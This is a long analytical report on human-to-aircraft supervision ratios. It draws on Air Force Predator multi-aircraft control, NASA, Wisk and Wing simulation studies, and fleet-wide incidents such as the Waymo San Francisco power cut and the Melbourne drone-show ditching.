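|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

McGrogan and Schneider concluded that one pilot could handle three aircraft if nothing urgent happened, but only two if something did. Urgent events usually arose without warning during routine surveillance, so a pilot could not count on a shift without them. They also simulated one aircraft in an emergency while another followed a target. Workload stayed above the threshold throughout that period.

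The percentages are less precise than they look. With four aircraft, the highest score was 385 on the routine shift and 351 on the shift with an urgent event, even though the urgent event should have raised it. McGrogan and Schneider attribute this to chance. The simulated pilot also attempts every task as soon as it arrives, whereas a real pilot would let some wait. But the program counts quiet monitoring as no work at all. With two aircraft on a routine shift, the pilot appears idle for nearly 35 percent of the time, but a real pilot would need some of that time to keep track of the aircraft and plan ahead.

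Communication caused many of the highest peaks in workload. When McGrogan and Schneider removed all radio and chat messages from a simulation with four aircraft, the highest score fell by 622 points. This fits Julie Adams's later observation that communication affected Wing pilots' workload more than the number of aircraft did.

Changing pilots also took time. A Predator stays up much longer than a pilot's shift at the controls, so pilots have to replace one another mid-flight. Taking over one aircraft, checking its systems and later briefing the next pilot took about 24 minutes. The pilot had to do this for one aircraft at a time, because each needed its own briefing. In the simulations, these tasks took up about 20 percent of a shift with one aircraft and 40 percent with four.

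The fourth aircraft also brought the smallest saving in pilots. In a separate simulation, which assumed that pilots could cope with every ratio, McGrogan and Schneider estimated that sharing pilots would reduce the number needed by 45 percent with two aircraft per pilot, 60 percent with three and 67 percent with four. Going from three aircraft to four would therefore add seven percentage points to the saving, while the time above the threshold on a routine shift rose from 4.6 to 21.5 percent.

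### Back to one crew per aircraft

In 2009, the Air Force still hoped to cut pilot numbers sharply by sharing pilots among aircraft. Its briefing slides compared two ways of keeping 50 of the larger MQ-9 Reapers on patrol around the clock (U.S. Air Force, 2009). The existing method needed 570 pilots, with ten for each patrol and 70 to fly aircraft to and from their patrol areas. The proposed method would need 150.

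Most of that saving would come from automation rather than from sharing pilots between aircraft. Running half of the patrols automatically, with 25 pilots monitoring them, would save 225 pilots, and automatic transit flights would save another 70. The other patrols would have five pilots each instead of ten, which would save the remaining 125. That reduction implies an average of about two aircraft per pilot, well short of the four that one pilot had controlled over Nevada.

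Two years later, McGrogan and Schneider still described multi-aircraft control as a future way of working, with a prototype station. The preliminary plans they described excluded missile strikes, because dividing a pilot's attention during a strike could lead to the deaths of friendly troops or civilians. The 2006 announcement, by contrast, had presented the ability to attack with one aircraft while three others waited as a benefit of the system.

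Cannady's *AF DCGS says goodbye to an old friend* records that the Air Force retired the Predator on 9 March 2018. Air Combat Command's fact sheet, *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)*, lists the aircraft's basic crew as one pilot and one sensor operator. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, an audit for the US Congress, found that the Air Force still had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its targets and was not tracking its progress towards having enough by 2024.

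Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC) tried again with the Reaper. On 6 December 2023, one pilot and one sensor operator at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico controlled three Reapers for about 30 minutes. This took fewer people per aircraft than the Predator arrangement, which had a sensor operator for each one, but the flying was simple. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the crew moved the aircraft's holding patterns and performed a climb and a descent. Ordinary ground stations controlled the takeoffs and landings, and handed the Reapers over to the new system in the air.

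In a photo caption, AFSOC calls this the first attempt to operate several remote aircraft from a single point of control. Predator pilots had done it 18 years earlier, so the claim is wrong for the Air Force as a whole. In *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise* (Givens), an officer described one crew per aircraft as the historical standard, and the article called it the status quo for the Reaper. Multi-aircraft control had reached combat in 2006, but it evidently did not become the normal way to fly the Predator or the Reaper. The thesis suggests a plausible reason, which is that the ratio was comfortable only on quiet missions and crews could not predict which missions would stay quiet.

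Even a successful 1:3 ratio would affect only a small part of the workforce. AFSOC's commander, Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, told reporters in 2023 that keeping a single Reaper on patrol took more than 150 people.

### What carries over to civil flight

The mistakes people made in these simulators probably carry over to civil flight, because they came from divided attention, not from anything specific to weapons. A delivery supervisor absorbed in spreading out landings could overlook a drone with a low battery, much as the MIT participants overlooked aircraft while rearranging their attacks. Checking unreliable software would also take time in any control room.

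The military ratios are much less useful. Cadets searched photographs for tanks, and Predator pilots positioned their aircraft so that the cameras could see a target. The supervisor of a parcel drone does neither, so they might manage more aircraft. But a Predator pilot with four aircraft also had four colleagues who watched the video and sometimes steered, so the 1:4 ratio does not show that a civil supervisor could manage four aircraft without that help.

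Flight times also differ. A Predator on routine surveillance could circle for hours, so a request to move it could often wait, but an air taxi cannot wait nearly as long. Short flights remove most of the need to change pilots mid-flight, since a delivery drone can land before its supervisor's shift ends. Large cargo aircraft on long routes would still need those changes.

Civil and military supervisors can also give up different things when they are overloaded. McGrogan and Schneider expected that a pilot with two urgent situations would have to choose between failing a mission and risking an aircraft. A civil supervisor can abandon a delivery and send the drone home, but a Predator pilot supporting troops in a firefight cannot easily leave. Some military drones, however, are expendable by design, such as the loitering munitions that AFSOC wants Reapers to direct, which circle over an area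 and then dive into a target. Losing an aircraft with passengers on board is never an acceptable way to reduce the workload.

Jamming also makes military ratios harder to compare with civil ones. Predators and Reapers mostly flew where few opponents could threaten the aircraft or their communications, but AFSOC now wants to operate where opponents can threaten both. An enemy who jams the links can cut a supervisor off from many aircraft when they most need help. Civil operators also lose links, but usually no opponent chooses when. A military ratio for flying under jamming would therefore depend heavily on what the aircraft can do alone, and would be a poor guide to how many aircraft a civil supervisor can attend to when the links work.

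## What NASA and drone companies measured

Civil researchers have tried much larger fleets than the Air Force did. In five projects by NASA and drone companies, one person supervised anywhere from three air taxis to 100 delivery drones. None of the projects is known to have added aircraft until the supervisor began to fail, so the figures mostly show the fleet sizes researchers chose to try rather than the most a supervisor could handle.

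### Where the limit of four came from

In January 2026, researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology presented their work on designing a display, *User-centered Design of Unmanned Aerial System Ground Control Station Interface for Multi-Vehicle Operations* (Sun, Carmody and colleagues, 2026). Some people took it as evidence for a limit of four aircraft per person, but the researchers were not trying to find the largest fleet one person could safely oversee.

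Aerospace America reported that the team ran simulations in which operators monitored several aircraft at once and commented on what the screens should show. The team also showed them static mock-ups of a display with ten vehicles. The operators worried about the amount of information and expected that watching ten vehicles would leave them much less attention for the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

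Nobody supervised ten aircraft. Operators can say that a still picture seems crowded, but that doesn't show how many problems they would miss in an hour. They might overestimate the difficulty, since people may get used to a busy screen, or underestimate how hard the work becomes when two aircraft have faults. Their concern also applied to one particular design, and a display that hid aircraft with no problems might have worried them less.

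The Langley team flew five real drones simultaneously, but each had its own supervisor, a 1:1 ratio. *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (Petty and Ghatas) describes another Langley project with the same arrangement. Five participants in two control rooms each supervised one simulated drone. In the hardest scenario, one drone diverted to an emergency landing site and another flew straight home across the routes of nearby drones. The project tested whether separate operators can share airspace, so it doesn't show whether one person can oversee five drones.

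Petty and Ghatas mention that trainees in an earlier Langley programme had difficulty spotting motor failures even when each oversaw only one drone, so the team added a motor display to the control software. Someone overseeing ten drones would need software to detect a failing motor.

The four-aircraft limit comes partly from Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation. She told Aerospace America that the authors had firmly indicated that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Six months later, Brinkmann wrote in the same magazine that NASA had found that monitoring more than four could overwhelm one person. The passages that the magazine quoted from the paper compare four vehicles with ten and do not cover five through nine.

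Those passages don't establish that four is safe, either. Operators consistently told the researchers that they "would not be able to monitor multiple vehicles at once" and would have to leave more of the routine work to automation. Michael Politowicz, a co-author of the paper, declined to give a single number for the industry. He said the answer depended on what the operator had to do, and that results for one kind of operation did not necessarily apply to another.

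### Three air taxis and real controllers

In July 2026, Wisk announced that it and NASA's Ames Research Center had simulated one person supervising three air taxis, the ratio Wisk plans to use (Wisk, 2026). The simulation linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View to Future Flight Central, a NASA simulator that reproduces an airport control tower with a 360-degree view. The simulated air taxis followed instrument flight routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart.

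Wisk's supervisors spoke directly with air traffic controllers provided by NASA. The controllers used their existing tools and procedures while also handling conventional traffic. Over four days, the teams ran routine flights and contingencies, such as an aircraft having to break off its approach and land somewhere else. Annie Cheng, a programme manager at Wisk, told Brinkmann that the scenarios also demonstrated how one supervisor might face more than one emergency at once.

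This trip would take at least 18 minutes at the speed Wisk plans for its air taxi, so keeping three aircraft in the air would mean a take-off or landing about every three minutes. Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated at a time or per day, so it is unknown whether the supervisors worked at that pace.

The teams recorded how long supervisors took to respond to calls, how long tasks were delayed, and how well supervisors understood the situation. They also collected workload ratings on the NASA-TLX and the Bedford Workload Scale, on which pilots rate their spare capacity for other tasks. However, the announcement included none of the results. Wisk did not disclose how many supervisors took part, how often a call went unanswered, what counted as a success, or how the same people performed with one aircraft.

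Wisk's announcement said the work "substantiates the feasibility" of 1:3, and according to Brinkmann, the company's message was that one supervisor can safely manage three aircraft. Without the measurements, an outsider cannot tell whether the supervisor answered every call promptly or the controllers had to call repeatedly. NASA's public wording was more cautious. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* quotes an agency overview of related research as saying that one pilot "could potentially" manage multiple aircraft in the future.

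Wisk had settled on three aircraft by 2022, long before the July simulation. According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026), the company considers the ratio essential to making air taxis affordable. Wisk had also tested the workload in other ways. Its *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) describes software that models sequences of tasks and predicts their workload before people try them. The July simulation therefore tested whether a ratio that Wisk's business plan depends on would work. The result would not show whether the limit is three or five aircraft, or whether it falls to two in difficult conditions.

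Before the July study, pilots in the NASA experiment behind Saephan and Sadler's queueing model had already talked to controllers while managing several simulated air taxis. Wisk told Brinkmann that the July study was the first of its kind in controlled airspace, but that is true only in a narrow sense, perhaps for flights under instrument rules. The NASA pilots often made radio errors even with four aircraft, so a count of such errors from July would be one of the most informative figures Wisk could publish.

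### One pilot, 76 delivery drones

The most detailed measurements come from the drone delivery company Wing. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested seven of the company's working pilots on its delivery software, connected to a simulator. The researchers discarded one pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six had supervised drones for about three years on average.

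Each pilot did two 60-minute trials on the same day, covering an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the first trial, three pilots had an average of 27 drones in flight from ten launch sites, and the other three had 31 from 24 sites. In the second, all six had 24 sites and an average of 76 drones. The average for the second trial fell from about 90 drones in the first week of testing to 62 in the second week, for reasons the researchers could not find.

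Wing's software assigned the orders, and the drones took off, delivered and landed by themselves. A Wing pilot can pause the system, which stops further launches, or order drones to land immediately. Pilots rarely use the landing command, so the researchers left it out of the study. The pilot essentially only had to decide whether to pause launches for the whole fleet.

Quiet ten-minute periods alternated with periods that contained an event. First one crewed aircraft flew near the drones, later two did, and finally the weather became too bad for flying. The pilots were told to pause launches if a crewed aircraft was low enough and either inside the inner part of the area or heading for it. The researchers chose the crewed aircraft's paths so that they should not require a pause, but the weather did require one.

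The pilots wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and armbands, which recorded signals such as heart rate, breathing, blinking, speech and muscle activity. An algorithm converted these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100. The researchers counted scores of 60 or more as overload and scores below 20 as too little work. They also asked the pilots to rate their own workload twice every ten minutes.

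| Measure | 27 drones, 10 sites | 31 drones, 24 sites | 76 drones, 24 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Workload score from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload as pilots rated it | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Viewing time on crewed traffic | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| Viewing time on Wing's drones | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 93% | 93% | 96% |

The sensor score hardly changed when the fleet more than doubled, and it never came close to overload. The pilots' own ratings were lower with the larger fleet. The lowest possible score on that scale is 14.3, so an average of 18.4 means most of the work felt very light.

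A computer model had given a very different picture. IMPRINT Pro, the Army program that ASSURE used for its delivery drones, predicted overload in all three conditions, with scores of 77.8 for the smaller fleets and 91.8 for the larger one. Adams and colleagues had set it up so that the workload of monitoring grows with the logarithm of the fleet:

workload = workload for one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln(number of drones))

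With this formula, going from 30 drones to 76 adds about 17 percent to the work of monitoring. The sensors registered an increase of about 1 percent in total workload. The levels are hard to compare because the program's scores, unlike the sensors', can exceed 100. But the formula overestimated the workload the extra drones added in these trials, even though its curve flattens as the fleet grows.

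The eye tracking suggests a reason. Pilots spent most of their time looking at crewed air traffic and, if anything, slightly less time looking at their own drones when they had more of them. They opened Wing's menus for individual drones about 30 times an hour and looked up information on crewed aircraft about 130 times an hour. In the trial with the larger fleet, the single crewed aircraft appeared in a part of the map that the pilots had mostly ignored, and they then looked there three times as often as before. Much of their work therefore depended on the other aircraft over Dallas, whose number does not rise when Wing launches more drones.

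Workload rose slightly when one crewed aircraft appeared, by about the same amount with either fleet size. When two appeared, the larger fleet produced a statistically detectable but very small increase, mostly in the later minutes. Average workload during the two-aircraft period was no higher than in the quiet periods, which the researchers had not expected.

Situation awareness is harder to judge from the table. The pilots answered three questions in every ten-minute period. One was which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and the other two were whether they expected to change the system's status or operation in the next few minutes. When no crewed aircraft posed a problem, naming any aircraft on the display counted as correct. The right answer to almost all the other questions was "no". A pilot who noticed neither the traffic nor the weather would still get at least 14 of the 18 answers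 (78 percent) right by naming aircraft at random and always answering "no".

The weather questions were more demanding. In the first trial, pilots had to notice that the wind speed in a short coded weather report had gone from 12 knots to 22. Four of the six pilots failed the next awareness question, about two minutes later, and three of those four also failed the following one, more than five minutes after the change. Adams and colleagues think the pilots probably hadn't noticed the new report. These pilots had only about 30 drones, and their workload scores were around 28.

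The researchers had put the weather report on a slide because Wing's normal weather tools would not have worked in the simulation. The lapse may therefore be weak evidence of how often Wing's pilots miss bad weather at work. But it means that a low workload score is poor evidence that a supervisor will notice the next problem.

Pilots did better on the weather in the second trial, when they had 76 drones, but by then they had also had an hour of practice. Every pilot had the larger fleet second, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more drones from that of experience. Many pilots said they felt busier at the start because they didn't know what to expect. That would have raised workload with the smaller fleets and helped hide any increase with the larger one.

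The trials support the conclusion that going from about 30 drones to 76 adds little to a pilot's workload for an hour when software handles each flight from launch to landing and the pilot decides only whether the whole fleet should keep launching. None of the events in the trials was a drone fault, and the pilots did not have to talk to staff at the launch sites, which they do in their normal job. Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance, but six pilots and one fixed order of trials are too little evidence for that claim.

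The researchers planned a second phase to vary other conditions, such as the size of the area, the density of drones in it and how varied its geography is. They expected these conditions to affect pilots more than the number of drones did. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* records that by March 2025, NASA's working group had heard of research in which communication requirements were the main cause of changes in workload and performance. Adams made a similar remark about Wing's pilots that July, presumably based on other data, because the first phase did not vary communication.

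### Rerouting drones and watching a hundred

NASA's Ames Research Center studied supervisors who had to change the routes of individual drones, which Wing's pilots never did. The center's delivery research began in early 2020, when NASA and Uber started designing control stations and job roles for food delivery by drone, according to Smith and colleagues. Their walkthrough used slides, and the later studies used working simulations.

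*A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) tested pilots who had to reroute several drones at once when part of the airspace suddenly closed. The tests varied in how many drones the closure affected, whether terrain was in the way, and whether pilots planned the new routes by hand or with help from automation.

Automation made the pilots faster, their new routes more efficient, and their perceived workload significantly lower. It did not make them significantly better at keeping the drones out of the closed area, because they nearly always succeeded by hand too. The time and effort it saved might still matter to a supervisor with other work to do.

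Pilots could usually move a drone sideways around the closed area with one new route, but when hills or other terrain got in the way, they often had to send the same drone several routes, which made the task longer. A few drones near high ground could take longer to reroute than a larger group over flat land, so the number of drones affected is an incomplete measure of the work.

The COVID-19 pandemic kept the pilots out of the laboratory, so they told a researcher by voice what to enter instead of using the controls themselves. Sadler and colleagues considered this an effective way to collect data. Both the manual and the automated condition used it, so comparing them is reasonable. The measured response times are a less reliable guide to those in a real control room, where a supervisor would click on a route directly.

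The figure of 100 drones comes from an interview-based study, *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* (Scheff, 2021), in which aviation experts tried a NASA interface. The interface displayed the drones on a central map, with lists of flights, events, alerts and sensor readings on either side. In the first simulation, the experts supervised 12 food delivery drones in downtown San Diego during a two-stage airspace closure. In the second, they supervised 100 drones, two of which developed a problem.

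Afterwards, the experts said they were confident they could handle the two situations in each simulation without passing a drone to a colleague, provided the drones were highly automated. They said that with 12 drones, they used the map to follow each one's position and progress. With 100, they said they spent less time on drones that were flying normally, relied more on the side panels, and mostly reacted to drones with a problem. The pilots in the more recent FleetScape experiment shifted in a similar way once they had more than ten drones.

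An expert with 100 drones therefore had to think about only two, which the interface had to identify. Scheff asked the experts how confident they were, and their answers are evidence that the displays seemed usable, but people who have just dealt with two faults may not know how they would deal with six. The type of event also changed with fleet size. Two separate faults may be easier to handle than one closure that forces several drones to change course, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the extra 88 drones.

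### Why the answers run from three to dozens

The five projects gave the person on the ground very different jobs.

| Project | Aircraft per person | The person's main work | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Langley | Several in simulation, ten in still pictures | Monitoring individual aircraft | Operators' comments |
| Wisk and NASA Ames | 3 | Supervising flights and talking to controllers | Response times and ratings, unpublished |
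| Adams and colleagues, Wing | 27 to 76 on average | Watching traffic and weather, pausing launches | Sensors, eye tracking and questions |
| Sadler and colleagues, Ames | Several | Rerouting drones around closed airspace | Response times, routes and ratings |
| Scheff, Ames | 12 and 100 | Responding to a closure or to faulty drones | Interviews after simulations |

The largest difference is how much of the work repeats for every aircraft. A supervisor's workload can be split roughly into two parts:

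total work = work shared by the whole fleet + (number of aircraft × work per aircraft)

A hypothetical example shows how the same person could easily supervise 76 delivery drones but be unable to supervise eight air taxis. In this example, watching the sky and the weather takes 20 minutes of every hour, however many aircraft are flying. Each delivery drone adds two seconds, so 30 drones require 21 minutes of work an hour and 76 require about 22 and a half. Each air taxi instead adds five minutes of route checks and radio calls, so three require 35 minutes and eight fill the hour.

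Wing had moved almost all of the work into the part shared across aircraft, but at Langley more of it had to be done separately for each one. In the usability studies that Politowicz and colleagues ran on an early version of the MPATH control station, each operator loaded the flight plan, launched the drone, watched it fly and landed it. Six operators did this with simulated drones and seven with real ones, always one drone at a time. People used to working this way have good reason to worry about supervising ten vehicles on one screen.

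The security-drone study, which arrived at a ratio of one supervisor to six drones, falls between these cases because routine checks of each drone limited how many one person could oversee. If a regulator required Wing's pilots to make the same checks, each pilot could probably oversee far fewer drones, even if the drones themselves didn't change.

Radio work also increases with the number of aircraft, as in Saephan and Sadler's model of air taxi calls. Wing's pilots had a chat window to watch, but none of them clicked on a message in 12 hours of trials. They spoke mainly to answer the researchers' questions.

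Wing's pilots met three crewed aircraft and one change in the weather per hour, regardless of how many drones they had. That is realistic, because traffic and weather depend on the area and not on the size of the fleet. But the hour-long trial included no faults, which become more frequent as the fleet grows. If a drone needed a person's help once in every 100 flight hours, a pilot with 30 drones would have a case about every three hours and 20 minutes, and a pilot with 76 drones about every hour and 20 minutes.

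The answer also depends on the choice of measure. People tend to express worry when asked to imagine a crowded screen and confidence when asked about two faults they have just handled. Sensors can detect strain but not whether the supervisor has overlooked something. Response times are more relevant to safety, but only if researchers also report the slowest responses and the unanswered calls or alerts.

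None of these methods measures the accident rate, which would take far more flying. The results for Wing's six pilots cover 12 hours of supervision. Even if those hours had been real flights with no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as one every four hours, at 95 percent confidence.

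## When several aircraft need help at once

In the Wing trials, one pilot oversaw about 76 delivery drones for an hour with little strain, but none of the drones developed a fault. A ratio is safe only if the supervisor can also cope when several aircraft need help within a few minutes. That can happen by coincidence or because one event affects many aircraft. The second case is much harder to plan for. Wisk simulated double emergencies with NASA but has not published the results.

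### When faults coincide

Suppose each aircraft needs help λ times per flight hour, at random moments, and each case takes the supervisor a time τ. While the supervisor deals with one aircraft, the chance that any particular other aircraft has no problem is exp(−λτ). The supervisor can finish undisturbed only if all N − 1 others have no problem, so the chance that at least one of them needs help is:

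chance of an overlap = 1 − exp(−(N − 1)λτ)

The table uses λ = 0.1, which means one case per aircraft every ten flight hours, and τ = 5 minutes. Both inputs are illustrative and do not come from a real fleet.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Share of time spent on cases | Chance of an overlap during a case | Average time between overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 202 hours |
| 6 | 5.0% | 4.1% | 41 hours |
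| 10 | 8.3% | 7.2% | 14 hours |
| 20 | 16.7% | 14.6% | 3.4 hours |

Going from three aircraft to 20 makes overlaps about 59 times as frequent, because there are more cases and each is more likely to coincide with another. A 1:20 ratio would still seem acceptable if judged by average workload, because a supervisor with 20 aircraft spends only a sixth of the time on cases, far below the 70 percent at which performance tends to suffer.

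The chance of an overlap depends heavily on how long each case takes and how often each aircraft needs help. If each case took 15 minutes, the chance would be 4.9 percent with three aircraft and 37.8 percent with 20. But delivery drones may need help less often than the table assumes. ASSURE's experts expected one unexpected event per drone per week. For a drone that flies 33 hours a week, that gives a λ of about 0.03, and the chance of an overlap with 20 drones and five-minute cases falls to just under 5 percent.

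The formula also assumes that a case takes no longer when two aircraft have problems than when one does, which is doubtful. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which drones explained their decisions on screen. When several events happened simultaneously, 83 percent of the students could not understand or check them all. The display was an early design that gave them too much information, so the percentage can't be generalized to other designs. But if supervisors take longer to work out what is happening when two aircraft have problems, overlaps will be more common than the formula predicts.

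### When one event affects the whole fleet

A common-cause event, which affects many aircraft at once, can put the whole fleet in the queue. For example, a thunderstorm on any summer afternoon could cause all 19 other aircraft to need help during the same five-minute case. If faults were independent, the chance of that would be less than one in 10³⁹.

What matters then is how long an aircraft can wait. If all the aircraft need help at the same moment, a supervisor working alone can reach this many of them in time, rounded down:

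aircraft reached in time = (time an aircraft can wait ÷ time per case) + 1

If all the aircraft need help at once, each case takes five minutes, and each aircraft can wait ten minutes, the supervisor can reach three in time. At a ratio of 1:3, that is the whole fleet. At 1:20, the other 17 would have to manage without help, since the last would wait 95 minutes for its turn. If each case took 30 seconds, the supervisor could reach all 20 in time.

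Storms are the most familiar reason that several aircraft need help at once. Strong wind drains all their batteries faster and can close their landing sites. A fire or a disabled aircraft on the pad can also close a site, and every aircraft heading there then needs a new destination.

Airspace can close over a much larger area. On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for about five hours. According to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had led to a system crash. A ground stop does not force airborne aircraft to land, but aircraft that cannot leave keep occupying their pads, so an air taxi already on its way might have nowhere to land.

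When a communications network fails, the supervisor loses contact with the whole fleet. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) reports that a global failure of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour during a US Navy test in August 2025. In Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink had difficulty carrying the data needed to control several vehicles, so a larger fleet can itself overload the link. Aircraft, which cannot drift until the network comes back as the boats did, would have had to continue or land by themselves.

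Interference with satellite navigation also affects every aircraft in an area, since they all rely on the same signals. Jamming drowns the signals out, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Spoofing may be harder to deal with because the supervisor's map can show an aircraft in the wrong place without warning.

Aircraft of the same model run the same software, so one fault can affect several at once. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut off their propellers in mid-air, four minutes apart, during tests of a software upgrade in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reported that faulty sensor readings had made the software treat the drones as already landed. It attributed the readings to rain, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* noted that the investigators' final report found no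 rain in the area. Whatever caused the faulty readings, a supervisor could not have saved the drones. The first fell from 217 feet, which takes about four seconds.

Drones that follow the same route can also hit the same obstacle. On 1 October 2025, an Amazon drone struck a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, at 9:49, according to the investigators' account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). A second drone took off at 9:56 and hit the same crane about two minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area for obstacles just before 7:00, but the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until around midday. The two collisions were related because the second drone faced the same hazard as the first.

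### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented surge of requests to remote staff involved Waymo's driverless taxis, whose software can request help from remote assistance agents. It happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power cut, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it began operating, and the rule had worked during smaller power cuts.

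Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

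Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, and after more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo pointed out that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so not all of them resulted from the backlog. A car that drove on after half an hour would still count toward the 96 percent, so the figure does not show that the stops were brief. Waymo did not disclose the number of requests or the response times.

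The delays also affected emergency services and public transit. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator on behalf of the city's emergency services, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Other driverless cars obstructed fire crews, and one delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

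A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had also raised the number of emergency calls by about 40 percent, so the dispatchers had little time to spare. A plan that relies on outside help can fail if the event that causes many vehicles to need help at once also keeps the helpers busy.

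SFMTA acknowledged that city records undercount the problems. The records also cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and some official figures conflict. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after a hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently because it counted each stop as a separate car. It also reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

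At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders cannot calculate how many more agents it would have needed or how much having fewer cars per agent would have helped. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure".

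Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These changes address power cuts, but heavy traffic can still stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, holiday traffic trapped Waymo cars in San Francisco until some ran out of battery and blocked the streets for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The mayor then asked the state for new standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

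### Five hundred drones in strong wind

The closest comparable case involving aircraft is a drone light show in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. The operator had approval to fly up to 1,050 drones with one pilot, according to Australia's Department of Infrastructure. That evening it launched 500, and 427 fell into the harbour.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* reconstructs the flight from a recording of the pilot's screen. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were out of position, and another 78 joined them over the next half minute. The swarm then moved automatically towards the show area, where the wind was more than twice the drones' limit. Within 30 seconds, over half of the drones were showing errors.

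The pilot's first order for the swarm to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any drones, but a second order five seconds later worked. Up to ten drones then reported autopilot failures. The procedure was to send each one home individually and, if that failed, to fly it back manually. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time. About two minutes after take-off, the control station lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds.

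A procedure for one faulty drone does not work when hundreds need help at once. Even if the pilot had needed only five seconds per drone, sending 400 home individually would have taken 33 minutes. Sending them home together would probably have caused collisions, because they had no sensors for avoiding each other. Holding position did not help much either, because the wind was too strong.

A similar wind would probably cause fewer collisions in a delivery fleet, because delivery drones don't fly in formation about a metre and a half apart. The time pressure could be similar, though. The pilot did not know that the control station displayed the wind speed, and the software gave no warning when the wind exceeded the limit. By the time the errors made the problem obvious, the pilot no longer had time to deal with the drones one by one.

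### Defences for a whole fleet

The strongest defence is automation that can make an aircraft safe without help, because it reduces the number of aircraft waiting for the supervisor. If 18 of 20 drones can land safely by themselves, the supervisor has only two to handle. Each aircraft needs enough spare energy to reach a landing site and a way to check that the site is clear. These requirements add weight and cost, and the energy reserve shortens the range.

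A response that is safe for one vehicle may not be safe when many vehicles do it at once. Stopping is usually reasonable for a self-driving car that can't interpret its surroundings, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block a city's streets. For aircraft, the landing site may be the constraint. Suppose 12 air taxis divert to one pad that can take a landing every two minutes, and each can wait ten minutes. Six land in time, and the other six run out of reserve energy, even though every aircraft followed its procedure. The company could prevent this by reserving an emergency landing slot for each aircraft before take-off. The number of slots would then limit the size of the fleet, however many aircraft the supervisor could handle.

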